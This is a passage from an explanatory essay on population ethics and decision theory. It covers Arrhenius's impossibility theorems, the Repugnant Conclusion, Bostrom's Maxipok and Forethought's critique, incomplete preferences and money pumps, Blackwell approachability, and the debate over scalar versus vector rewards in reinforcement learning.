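- *Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
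- *Addition*: if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people at an even lower level.
- *Minimal non-extreme priority*: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
- *No Repugnant Conclusion*: some population with very high welfare is at least as good as every population with very low positive welfare.
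- *No Sadistic Conclusion*: adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare.
- *No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion*: a perfectly equal population is at least as good as an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The proof leads to a circular ranking of populations. Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* disputes the theorem but lists the populations its proof uses. As an illustration, let 100 be very high welfare and 3 or less be very low. Suppose n is 10 and ten people at 100 are at least as good as any population at a very low level.

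1. Take 20 people at 100. Adding 4,000 people at 0.5 is at least as good as adding one person at −1, because the Sadistic Conclusion is ruled out.
2. By the priority condition, 20 people at 100 and one at −1 are at least as good as 10 at 100 and 11 at 3.
3. The first population in step 1 has 4,020 people and an average of 0.995. An equal population of 4,020 people at 1 is at least as good, because the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is ruled out. Together with steps 1 and 2, this makes it at least as good as 10 people at 100 and 11 at 3.
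4. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 4,020 at 2, which by dominance are better than 4,020 at 1. Ten people at 100 are therefore better than 10 at 100 and 11 at 3, so it is bad to add the 11.
5. By the addition condition, it is at least as bad to add 4,010 people at 2.
6. But 10 people at 100 and 4,010 at 2 make 4,020 people who are all better off than 4,020 at 1, so by dominance they are better.

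Steps 3 and 5 rank a population of 4,020 people at 1 at least as high as a population with 10 people at 100 and 4,010 at 2. Step 6 ranks the first population lower, which is a contradiction. The same steps lead to a contradiction with a different n or a larger starting population, as long as we add enough people at 0.5.

This is claim 4, with welfare levels in place of preferences. The proof needs only a transitive ranking, so an evaluator who ranks populations without scoring them has the same problem. Arrhenius presents a later theorem in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), with conditions that are weaker still and, in his view, more compelling. The proofs are intricate, so Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* offers shorter ones and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, Arrhenius's favourite.

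### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Thomas states the theorems as "these conditions imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion", so somebody who believes the conditions can read the theorems as an argument for that conclusion. The total meets the other five conditions above, so accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is enough to avoid the impossibility in this theorem.

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers signed the 2021 joint statement by Zuber and colleagues that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. The signatories included John Broome, Greaves, Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher William MacAskill. *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for*, a post about the statement, quotes its central sentence, that avoiding the conclusion "should no longer be the central goal driving population ethics research." Some signed because they think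 the Repugnant Conclusion is true, others because they are unsure but think it would be no great problem if it were.

Many of the signatories do not endorse the conclusion, and their number is not an argument for it. There are better reasons to doubt the intuition against it. Nobody can picture the difference between a billion people and a trillion, and people who try to imagine a life barely worth living may imagine a bad one, although a life at 1 is by definition good for the person who has it. Someone who keeps all this in mind may still find it absurd to give up a flourishing civilisation for a vast number of such lives.

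### Lexical superiority

Another reply gives very good lives priority over all others. The evaluator first compares the total welfare of people above some threshold and uses everyone else's welfare only to break ties. Then no number of lives at 1 can outweigh ten lives at 100. The proof fails at step 3 because averaging 100s with 0.5s assumes that enough small numbers can offset the large ones.

It is difficult to decide where to put the threshold. Suppose we lower welfare from 100 to 1, one point at a time. If a large enough population at each level is better than any given population one point higher, then 99 steps lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Avoiding it requires a step, say from 51 to 50, where no number of lives at the lower level can make up for a certain number at the higher one. Thornley explains in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently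 of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that Arrhenius's theorems assume that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Someone who denies this can hold a lexical view that meets all of Arrhenius's conditions.

But Thornley argues that this escape does not work for real decisions, because every action that affects the population could have more than one result. He amends the theorems to cover such risks, and these versions don't need the assumption about slight differences. For example, a lexical view that compares expected totals ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of a single life above the threshold as better than the certainty of a trillion lives just below it. This view also has no scalar measure if both totals can be any real number, as Debreu's argument shows (claim 2).

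### A range of critical levels

The last main reply is to use a range of critical levels, such as 0 to 5, and rank one population above another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. Sen's partial comparability treats exchange rates between people in the same way.

| Comparison | Level 0 | Level 5 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100, or 2,000 at 1 | 1,000 against 2,000 | 950 against −8,000 | Unranked |
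| Adding 5 people at −10, or 100 at 4 | −50 against 400 | −75 against −100 | Unranked |
| Z, or A+ | 2,000 against 1,796 | −8,000 against −8,204 | Z is better |

This evaluator is not committed to the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit's argument does not refute it either, because A is unranked against both A+ and Z. But Arrhenius's conditions also require the evaluator to affirm that adding a hundred good lives is at least as good as adding five bad ones, which it cannot do.

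Gaps in the ranking can also appear in cases that look easy. Suppose a policy raises one existing person's welfare by 10 and also adds 100 people at 4. The change in score is 410 at a critical level of 0 and −90 at a level of 5, so the policy is unranked against doing nothing, although it benefits somebody and harms nobody. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because the added lives can leave a clear gain or loss unranked. A wider range of critical levels avoids more of the unwelcome conclusions but leaves more gaps in the ranking.

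Some decisions don't depend on the choice of measure or critical level. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers the possibility that every theory recommends the same climate policy, given the facts. For example, a policy that makes a population's members better off without changing its size scores higher on all three measures and at every critical level.

### Survival as the single objective

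Much of the dispute would also stop mattering in practice if one quantity could stand in for the value of the whole future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed the probability of avoiding an *existential catastrophe*, which he defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if nobody died.

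Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four." Suppose civilisation could flourish in space for a billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that value, about the same as the expected loss from one more percentage point of risk today. Realistic policies speed up or slow down progress by decades at most, so a tiny change in risk matters more than their effect on its pace. Bostrom's rule of thumb *Maxipok*, introduced in 2002 and restated in 2013, is that people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

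The case for Maxipok is strongest if nearly every acceptable future is about equally good and every catastrophe is worth about nothing in comparison. Expected value is then the probability of an acceptable outcome multiplied by a constant, so ranking policies by expected value gives the same order as ranking them by that probability, as Maxipok does. Two people could disagree about how much a good future is worth, because one uses total welfare and the other uses average welfare, and still rank every policy in the same order.

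Bostrom himself attached this condition, remarking that the idea of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, quotes this remark in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of Maxipok that calls the condition *Dichotomy*. Dichotomy requires that futures cluster at two values, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can move them anywhere else.

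### Survival and the quality of what survives

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, S and F. *Surviving*, S, is the probability of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing. *Flourishing*, F, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own views, raising S to 100% would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising F to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival.

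These figures compare completely solving each of two problems, and nobody has a plan for solving either. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 across the range of estimates Forethought considers reasonable, so the 36 is only an illustration. Forethought also concedes that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it is probably because such work is hard to do. Rules for governing space, for example, may need international agreement, whereas one country can stockpile protective equipment by itself.

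Its argument about correlation does not depend on the exact numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9% of the best future's value. A planner who multiplies an average S by an average F will therefore overrate work on survival.

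Following maxipok can lead to the wrong policy if Dichotomy is false. In an example from Forethought, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without this government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone following maxipok would still choose it, because it raises the probability of survival.

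A defender of Maxipok can reply that the 5% loss would not last, because any reasonably good civilisation may eventually work out what is best and do it. Forethought answers that a dictator who never dies might discover what is valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and any thriving civilisation comes close to it. One such measure is a function of total welfare that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. It ranks populations exactly as total welfare does, so it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but it treats gambles differently. Forethought objects that the badness of suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hellish future ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If so, futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are, and even a minute chance of the worst ones could outweigh everything good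 about survival.

The reverse possibility also supports Dichotomy. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. But different groups might control different parts of space, and if one group in five puts its share to the best use, the future is worth about 20% of the maximum. This objection is the most convincing of Forethought's because it doesn't depend on which use is best.

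Another defence, which doesn't rely on Dichotomy, is that every effect except extinction fades over time. Forethought, however, considers it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will die out, for instance because advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Because the situation is unprecedented, a sceptic could reasonably give this judgement much less weight.

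### Replies in 2026

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 post summarising the critique, replied that the critique conflates a strict version of Maxipok with a rule of thumb, which may be valuable even if the strict version is false. This is a fair point about Bostrom's 2013 wording. People who work on pandemics or AI accidents usually can't estimate F, and they may make better decisions with a proxy they can reason about than with a correct formula and invented inputs. But people who use a rule of thumb need to know its exceptions, such as the world government case.

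In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, one reader doubted that the future is good on balance and expected it to be neutral. A neutral future would undermine both proposals, because raising S is worthwhile only if F is positive. Another reader asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future, which the essays describe as unlikely, when society could look for reliable improvements on its current state. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, said the scale can mislead, because a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one sounds barren but could be far better than the world today.

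Forethought treats a future as having near-zero value if it is worth less than 0.1% of the best feasible one, and it defines "survival" as avoiding such futures. By that definition, a free and happy civilisation could count as a failure to survive because a future more than 1,000 times as valuable was feasible.

The dispute between Bostrom and Forethought is about which scalar to use (claim 1). Multiplying S and F combines two quantities into one number, and both sides would rank every policy by its score. The product also brings back the problem Maxipok seemed to avoid, because someone has to decide what F measures. Suppose one policy offers a 90% chance of a future with 10 people, each with welfare 100, and another offers an 80% chance of a future with 2,000 people, each with welfare 1, with catastrophe scored as zero.

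| Measure | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 90% | 80% |
| Expected total | 900 | 1,600 |
| Expected average | 90 | 0.8 |
| Expected score at a critical level of 5 | 855 | −6,400 |

For an evaluator who accepts every critical level from 0 to 5, the second policy is better at level 0 and the first is better at level 5, so F has no single value. Unlike Bostrom or Forethought, this evaluator objects to using any scalar.

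## Choosing without a complete ranking

An evaluator who rejects every scalar measure still has to choose. They can discard dominated options, add any comparisons they can justify, and pick from the remaining options by a procedure that doesn't rely on a score.

A planner who uses Sen's partial comparability might accept any exchange rate from 0.5 to 2, where the rate is the value of one of the second stakeholder's units measured in the first's. The table shows scores at both ends of that range for the four options of the main example and for A-plus, a version of A that gives the first stakeholder one more unit. Each score is linear in the exchange rate, so an option that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher at every rate in between.

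| Option | Outcomes | Score at a rate of 0.5 | Score at a rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | (11, 0) | 11 | 11 |
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| B | (4, 4) | 6 | 12 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 20 |
| D | (3, 3) | 4.5 | 9 |

As before, the planner can rank the other options above D but can't rank B against A. The planner also can't rank B against A-plus, a slight improvement on A. Philosophers use gaps that remain after a small improvement as evidence that some options are incomparable. These gaps also lead to the main objection to leaving options unranked.

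### Whether the gaps are real

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes someone who could become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling, and who prefers neither career. If the two careers were equally good, adding a dollar to the lawyer's salary would make law the better career. But an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice, so the careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incomparable. This is the *small-improvement argument*, and the philosopher Joseph Raz called such insensitivity to improvements the "mark of incommensurability".

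According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes them. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang questions the assumption that one thing can only be better than, worse than or equally as good as another. She thinks the two careers may be *on a par*, which is a fourth relation. A planner can treat parity as a kind of incomparability, because it also leaves the pair unranked.

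John Broome thinks these cases show vagueness. Suppose we compare B with (5, 0), then with (5.1, 0), and so on up to (13, 0). B is better than the options at the start of the series and worse than those at the end, and in between there is a zone where neither seems better. If an option in this zone were incomparable with B, "B is better" and "this option is better" would both be false. The edges of the zone are presumably blurred, though. Near the upper edge there would be an option for which "B is better" is false, while "this option is better" is neither true nor false. Broome argues that this can't happen, because if one of these claims is false and the other is not, the other must be true. He concludes that the zone contains only borderline cases, like people who are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Critics have offered counterexamples to his principle.

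Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She replies that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, as a legislature does when it sets the age of adulthood, but stipulating that a legal career is better would leave the original question open. In practice, her view and the vagueness view give the planner much the same ranking. If "better" is vague, the planner can rank two options only when every reasonable way of making the word precise gives the same answer. The planner applies that test by comparing the two score columns.

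It would matter more if the gaps were due to ignorance. If one exchange rate is correct and the planner doesn't know which, they can assign probabilities to the possible rates and take the average. For example, if every rate from 0.5 to 2 is equally likely, the average is 1.25, which gives A a score of 10, B 9 and C 12.5. The planner then has a complete ranking and a scalar measure, and the only dispute left is over the formula (claim 1). Ignorance is a good explanation when more evidence would narrow the range, as it might for two patients' pain, but it doesn't explain well why somebody who knows all about two careers still can't rank them.

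Claim 3 is therefore plausible for some choices, though the small-improvement argument doesn't prove it. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and find that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice.

### A set of utility functions

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who argued that rationality does not require completeness. In 1962 Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He showed that even without completeness, some utility function agrees with all of a person's preferences, though like any scalar it also ranks options the person has left unranked.

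A set of functions avoids this problem. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) keep the other conditions for expected utility and assume that the possible outcomes form a compact set, such as a finite list or all vectors with entries from 0 to 10. They prove that there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The first lottery is strictly better if at least one function also gives it a strictly higher expected utility.

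With finitely many outcomes, each lottery is a list of probabilities. By independence, whether lottery p is at least as good as lottery q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q. The directions that count as improvements form a convex cone, because adding two improvements gives another, and by continuity the cone includes its boundary. A *half-space* is everything on one side of a line or plane, including the line or plane itself. A cone of this kind is the region shared by all the half-spaces that contain it and whose boundaries pass through its tip. The coefficients of each boundary, one per outcome, are a utility function. If the ranking is complete, the cone is itself a half-space (unless everything ties), so one function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

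The planner's set needs only two functions, one for each score column. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique, roughly up to changes that don't affect the ranking, such as rescaling a function or adding a mixture of two existing ones. A single function couldn't represent the ranking. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. A single function would have to give anchovy the same utility as both, even though pepperoni needs a higher utility than mushroom. B would likewise need the same score as both A and A-plus.

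### Harsanyi's theorem with gaps

Harsanyi's theorem gave the best argument for a single score, but it assumed that society and individuals both have complete rankings. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) remove that assumption in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

In the simplest case, every stakeholder has a complete ranking and only society's has gaps. Pareto indifference then requires every utility function in society's set to give the same expected utility to any two lotteries that all stakeholders consider equally good. Harsanyi's proof therefore applies to each function separately and shows that it is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities. Each function has its own list of weights, whereas Harsanyi's theorem has a single list for society. If the stakeholders' own preferences also have gaps, the sums use several utility functions for each person.

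Most of Harsanyi's argument therefore still holds without completeness, but it no longer yields a single scalar. The planner must still prefer a coin toss between A and C over B, as both stakeholders do, even though neither A nor C is now better than B.

Some philosophers hold that if someone prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023) proves in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that this principle is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, so anyone with such preferences has to reject one of the two.

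Francis and Gustafsson reject the principle. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation to an even chance of a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days or one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation in proportion to their amounts would presumably choose the certain job. Yet they might not prefer it to either job in the gamble. This reply is convincing because the certain job offers more money and more vacation than the gamble does on average. Requiring it to be better overall than at least one of the jobs in the gamble would ignore how gains and losses balance across the two.

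### Trades that end in a loss

Suppose the planner has A-plus and somebody offers B in exchange. The planner doesn't prefer A-plus to B, and so accepts. The same person then offers A for B, and the planner accepts again, because the planner doesn't prefer B to A either. The first stakeholder now has 10 instead of 11, and the second still has nothing. A planner who considered A-plus and B equally good would have refused the second trade, because B would then be better than A.

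This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards even though they knew about all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that this version is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the planner can stop at B and lose nothing by their own standards. But he argues that accepting the first trade is still a mistake. Making both trades is irrational, and a sequence of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices is. The irrational choice must be the first trade, because by the second trade A-plus is gone and the planner doesn't prefer B to A. What somebody does later can't affect whether a choice was rational when they made it, so the first trade is a mistake even if the planner stops at B.

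Gustafsson concludes that the planner should avoid any choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. But he then constructs a money pump that works against a planner who follows this rule. The planner starts with A, (10, 0), and knows that four offers are coming. Accepting an offer ends the series.

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses |
|---|---|---|
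| 1 | (9, 0) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | (8, 0) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B, (4, 4) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | The planner keeps A, (10, 0) |

The planner reasons backwards from the last offer:

- *Offer 4*: (3, 4) and A are unranked, so the planner might choose either.
- *Offer 3*: refusing could lead to (3, 4), which is worse than B. It can't lead to anything better than B, because A is unranked against B. The planner would accept B.
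- *Offer 2*: the choice is in effect between (8, 0) and B. These are unranked, so the planner might choose either.
- *Offer 1*: refusing could lead to (8, 0), which is worse than (9, 0), and can't lead to anything better, because B is unranked against (9, 0). The planner accepts.

The planner ends up with (9, 0), although refusing every offer would have kept (10, 0). Unlike in the simple money pump, the planner has no permissible way to avoid this loss.

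### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that someone with gaps in their preferences can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. In the simple money pump, the planner who gives up A-plus for B must then refuse A. In the longer one, a planner who has refused B won't accept (3, 4), and one who has refused (9, 0) won't accept (8, 0). Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. A is better than (9, 0) and B is not worse, so the planner no longer has a reason to accept the first offer as a precaution.

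Thornley also argues that the policy never forces anyone to act against their preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the person can foresee the whole series of choices. Suppose someone gave up X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because it is worse than X. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X, so giving up X could only have led to something worse. A person who foresaw this would have kept X.

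Gustafsson's argument assumes that past refusals don't matter, which he defends separately. Once the planner has turned down A-plus and it is gone, he says, only the planner's preferences between the remaining options should guide the choice. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

Thornley's policy has drawbacks. If two planners with identical preferences both have B and are offered A, the policy can let one accept but forbid the other because that planner once had A-plus. A government would have to keep a record of what earlier governments turned down and treat it as binding. The policy also rules out every remaining option if bad luck makes them all worse than one the planner gave up. Suppose the planner trades A-plus for B, a flood then reduces B to (2, 2), and A is available.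 The policy rules out both keeping (2, 2) and taking A. The planner should plainly take A, so the policy needs an exception for surprises.

A more general worry is that the refusals gradually fill in the ranking. A planner who has given up A-plus for B has to act as if B were better than A, and after enough such choices might behave like somebody with complete preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen studies a similar rule and proves limits on this effect. No gaps are filled unless unforeseen options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how much of the ranking fills in. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it walks towards the hay, but this doesn't show that it ever preferred hay.

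Thornley argues against a claim in the AI safety literature that advanced artificial agents must act as if they maximise expected utility, because they would otherwise pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. His reply is strong against that claim, since a machine that follows the policy avoids the loss. Gustafsson is making a claim about what rationality requires, and the sunk-cost objection is stronger there. But the objection seems misplaced for a planner who is responsible for a whole series of decisions. The first stakeholder can reasonably complain about losing a unit that nobody else gained, and the planner can't adequately answer that A-plus was no longer available, because the planner gave it up.

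### Procedures for choosing

Avoiding a sure loss doesn't settle whether the planner should choose A, B or C. Several procedures can, but only some of them bring back a single number.

| Procedure | Choice in the main example | Where a single number returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose any undominated option | A, B or C | Nowhere in the procedure |
| Keep the default unless another option is better | A if A is the default; A, B or C if D is | Nowhere |
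| Require at least 4 for each stakeholder | B | Only if no option passes and the planner measures shortfalls |
| Give the first stakeholder strict priority | A | Nowhere, unless someone numbers a finite list |
| Present the Pareto set to an accountable body | The body decides | Possibly in the body's own reasoning |

*Choosing any undominated option* is the most permissive rule. It requires no exchange rate, although a choice from a convex set is consistent with some weights even if the planner had none in mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best according to at least one of the functions being considered. This rule excludes B because no weighted sum ranks it first. Someone who values equality will probably prefer the permissive rule.

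Bewley proposed *keeping the default*. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes this rule as choosing an alternative over the default if and only if the incomplete preference ranks the alternative higher. A planner who starts with A-plus would keep it and never enter the series of trades. But the rule favours whoever benefits from existing arrangements. If A is the default, the second stakeholder stays at 0, and if C is the default, the first stays at 0.

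A planner could instead fill the gaps cautiously by giving each option the lowest score it gets at any acceptable exchange rate. This produces a scalar, but the resulting ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we measure everything in the first stakeholder's units, as in the table of scores, A gets 10 and C gets 5. If we use the second stakeholder's units, A is worth between 5 and 20 and C is always worth 10, so A gets 5 and C gets 10. The order reverses even though the options and the range of exchange rates are the same.

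*Minimum thresholds* don't require the planner to compare stakeholders, because each threshold is set on one stakeholder's own scale. At a threshold of 3 each, B and D both pass, so the planner still has to discard dominated options. At a threshold of 5 each, no option passes. The planner can then either decide whose threshold to lower and by how much, or choose the option that comes closest. If closeness is measured by the largest shortfall, B misses by 1, D by 2, and A and C by 5. The largest shortfall is a scalar measure, and it treats one missing unit as equally serious for both stakeholders.

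*Strict priority* ranks every pair, but no scalar can represent it if outcomes can be any real number (claim 2). It also ranks (10, 0) above (9.9, 100), which few people would accept. A more moderate version adds a threshold. For example, guaranteeing the second stakeholder at least 4 and then doing as well as possible for the first selects B. But even a tiny drop below the threshold still outweighs any gain to the first stakeholder.

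*Presenting the Pareto set* leaves the decision to a parliament, a board or another accountable body. Advisers would omit D and describe A, B and C, and they could explain what each choice commits the body to. For instance, choosing A over B on the basis of total welfare makes sense only if a unit for the second stakeholder is worth less than 1.5 units for the first. People whom others can question and replace then make the ethical judgement. The aggregation problem remains, since the members may disagree and their votes may form a cycle.

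The list can also become too long. If 100 options have random, independent outcomes, about 5 on average are undominated with two stakeholders, 14 with three and 28 with four. Somebody then has to shorten the list before the body sees it, and may use a formula.

### Steering an average into a target

Thresholds become more useful when a decision recurs, because different stakeholders can get good results in different years. The mathematician David Blackwell studied this in 1956. In his model, a player and an opponent each choose an action in every round, and their choices together determine a vector of payoffs. The player wants the running average of these vectors to get closer and closer to a *target set*, whatever the opponent does. A target set is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that guarantees this.

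Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states the theorem for targets that are convex and include their own boundary. Such a target is approachable if and only if, for every half-space that contains it, the player has a way of choosing, possibly at random, that puts the expected payoff of a single round inside the half-space whatever the opponent does. Each condition involves only one weighted sum, so the theorem replaces a problem about vectors with many problems about scalars.

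For example, suppose a storm hits one of two regions every year, and a planner has to divide a protection budget between them without knowing which it will hit. The region that escapes gets 8. The other gets 8 times its share of the budget, so half the budget gives it 4. The target is an average of at least 6 for both regions.

Always dividing the budget equally doesn't guarantee this, because a region that the storm hits every year would get an average of 4. To see whether another strategy does, we can check every half-space that contains the target. Each consists of the points where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least some number c, with nonnegative weights that we can scale to add up to 1. Then c is at most 6. Suppose the planner gives region 1 a share of w₁ and region 2 a share of w₂. If the storm hits region 1, the weighted sum is 8w₁² + 8w₂, which equals 8(1 − w₁w₂). If it hits region 2, the sum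 is the same. Since w₁w₂ is never more than ¼, the sum is always at least 6, so the target is approachable. A target of 6.5 is not approachable, because with equal weights the planner can guarantee a weighted sum of only 6.

The proof of the theorem also provides an algorithm. In each round the player does the following:

1. Find the point in the target set that is nearest to the running average.
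2. Use the gaps between the average and that point as weights.
3. Choose the action that guarantees the best weighted sum in the worst case.

Here this means dividing the budget in proportion to how far each region's average is below 6. If neither average is below 6, any division will do. The table shows the first six years if the planner begins with an equal division and the storm then always hits the region with the smaller share.

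| Year | Budget for regions 1 and 2 | Storm hits | Outcomes | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | Region 1 | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| 2 | 100%, 0% | Region 2 | (8, 0) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | Region 1 | (0, 8) | (4, 5.33) |
| 4 | 75%, 25% | Region 2 | (8, 2) | (5, 4.5) |
| 5 | 40%, 60% | Region 1 | (3.2, 8) | (4.64, 5.2) |
| 6 | 63%, 37% | Region 2 | (8, 2.96) | (5.2, 4.83) |

After year 3, for instance, region 1 is 2 below the target and region 2 is 0.67 below, so region 1 gets three-quarters of the budget in year 4. If the storms continue in the same way, both averages are about 5.8 after 100 years.

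The distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The algorithm ensures that the expected payoff of a new round never increases the accumulated shortfall in its existing direction. At worst, each new step is at right angles to the old shortfall. Somebody who takes T equal steps, each at right angles to the line back to the starting point, ends up √T steps away, and dividing by T to get an average gives 1/√T.

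The planner still maximises a scalar in every round, a weighted sum, but nobody has to choose the weights because they follow from the target and the results so far. The guarantee doesn't depend on interpersonal comparisons either. Measuring region 2's outcomes in different units would change how the planner divides the budget each year, but not whether both averages approach the target. The ethical judgements are the choice of target and the assumption that a region's good years make up for its bad ones. That assumption is reasonable for income but much less so for deaths. The method also doesn't help with one-off decisions.

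*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to single decisions. Its example is two driving policies for an autonomous car, one designed for comfort and the other for speed. In a direct comparison, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, but a majority prefers a random mixture of the two to either one alone, because the mixture is acceptable on both criteria. A designer could set a target that the chosen policy must win at least 40% of comparisons on each criterion, or at least 30% on each with the two shares adding up to 90% or more. If no policy can guarantee this against every alternative, the method selects the one whose worst-case distance from the target is smallest.

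Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce the result of any weighted sum of the criteria, and that some target sets give results no weighted sum can. In their user study, the method's randomised policies did better on people's overall preferences than the policy chosen from overall comparisons alone. A target set is therefore more flexible than a set of weights, but when no policy can reach the target, the distance to it is again a single score. The formula for that distance determines how much a shortfall in comfort counts against a shortfall in speed.

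## Training a machine on one reward when people disagree

Most reinforcement learning uses a single number as the reward, so the designer of a self-driving car who wants both comfort and speed usually has to combine them before training starts. The agent receives this reward after each action and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, quoted in lecture slides from McGill University (2022), is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal.

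### Whether one reward is enough

Sutton and three co-authors later went further in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), proposing that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. They acknowledged conflicting goals, writing that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Their best argument is that a method built for one kind of problem seldom works on others, while a method that can maximise any reward also handles the special cases. According to McGill University slides on the paper, specialised approaches to AI have made great progress separately but are hard to combine.

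Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but a weighted sum can't select every undominated option. They also answer the argument about generality by pointing out that vector rewards are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one entry.

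That reply is less decisive than it sounds, because an agent with a vector still needs a rule for choosing. If the rule is a weighted sum, the agent will choose what it would have chosen with a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is that vectors help when the goal changes. In the main example, an agent trained on the equal-weight sum learns that A and C are worth 10 each and B is worth 8. If its designer then doubles the weight on the second stakeholder, the agent can't update these scores, because they don't show how much each stakeholder received. An agent that has learned the vectors (10, 0) for A, (4, 4) for B and (0, 10) for C can immediately calculate that C is now worth 20.

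Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain. Since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, they conclude that no single signal could combine the two. This doesn't follow, because a single reward can depend on the animal's state and count pain heavily as soon as it starts.

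### What a scalar reward can express

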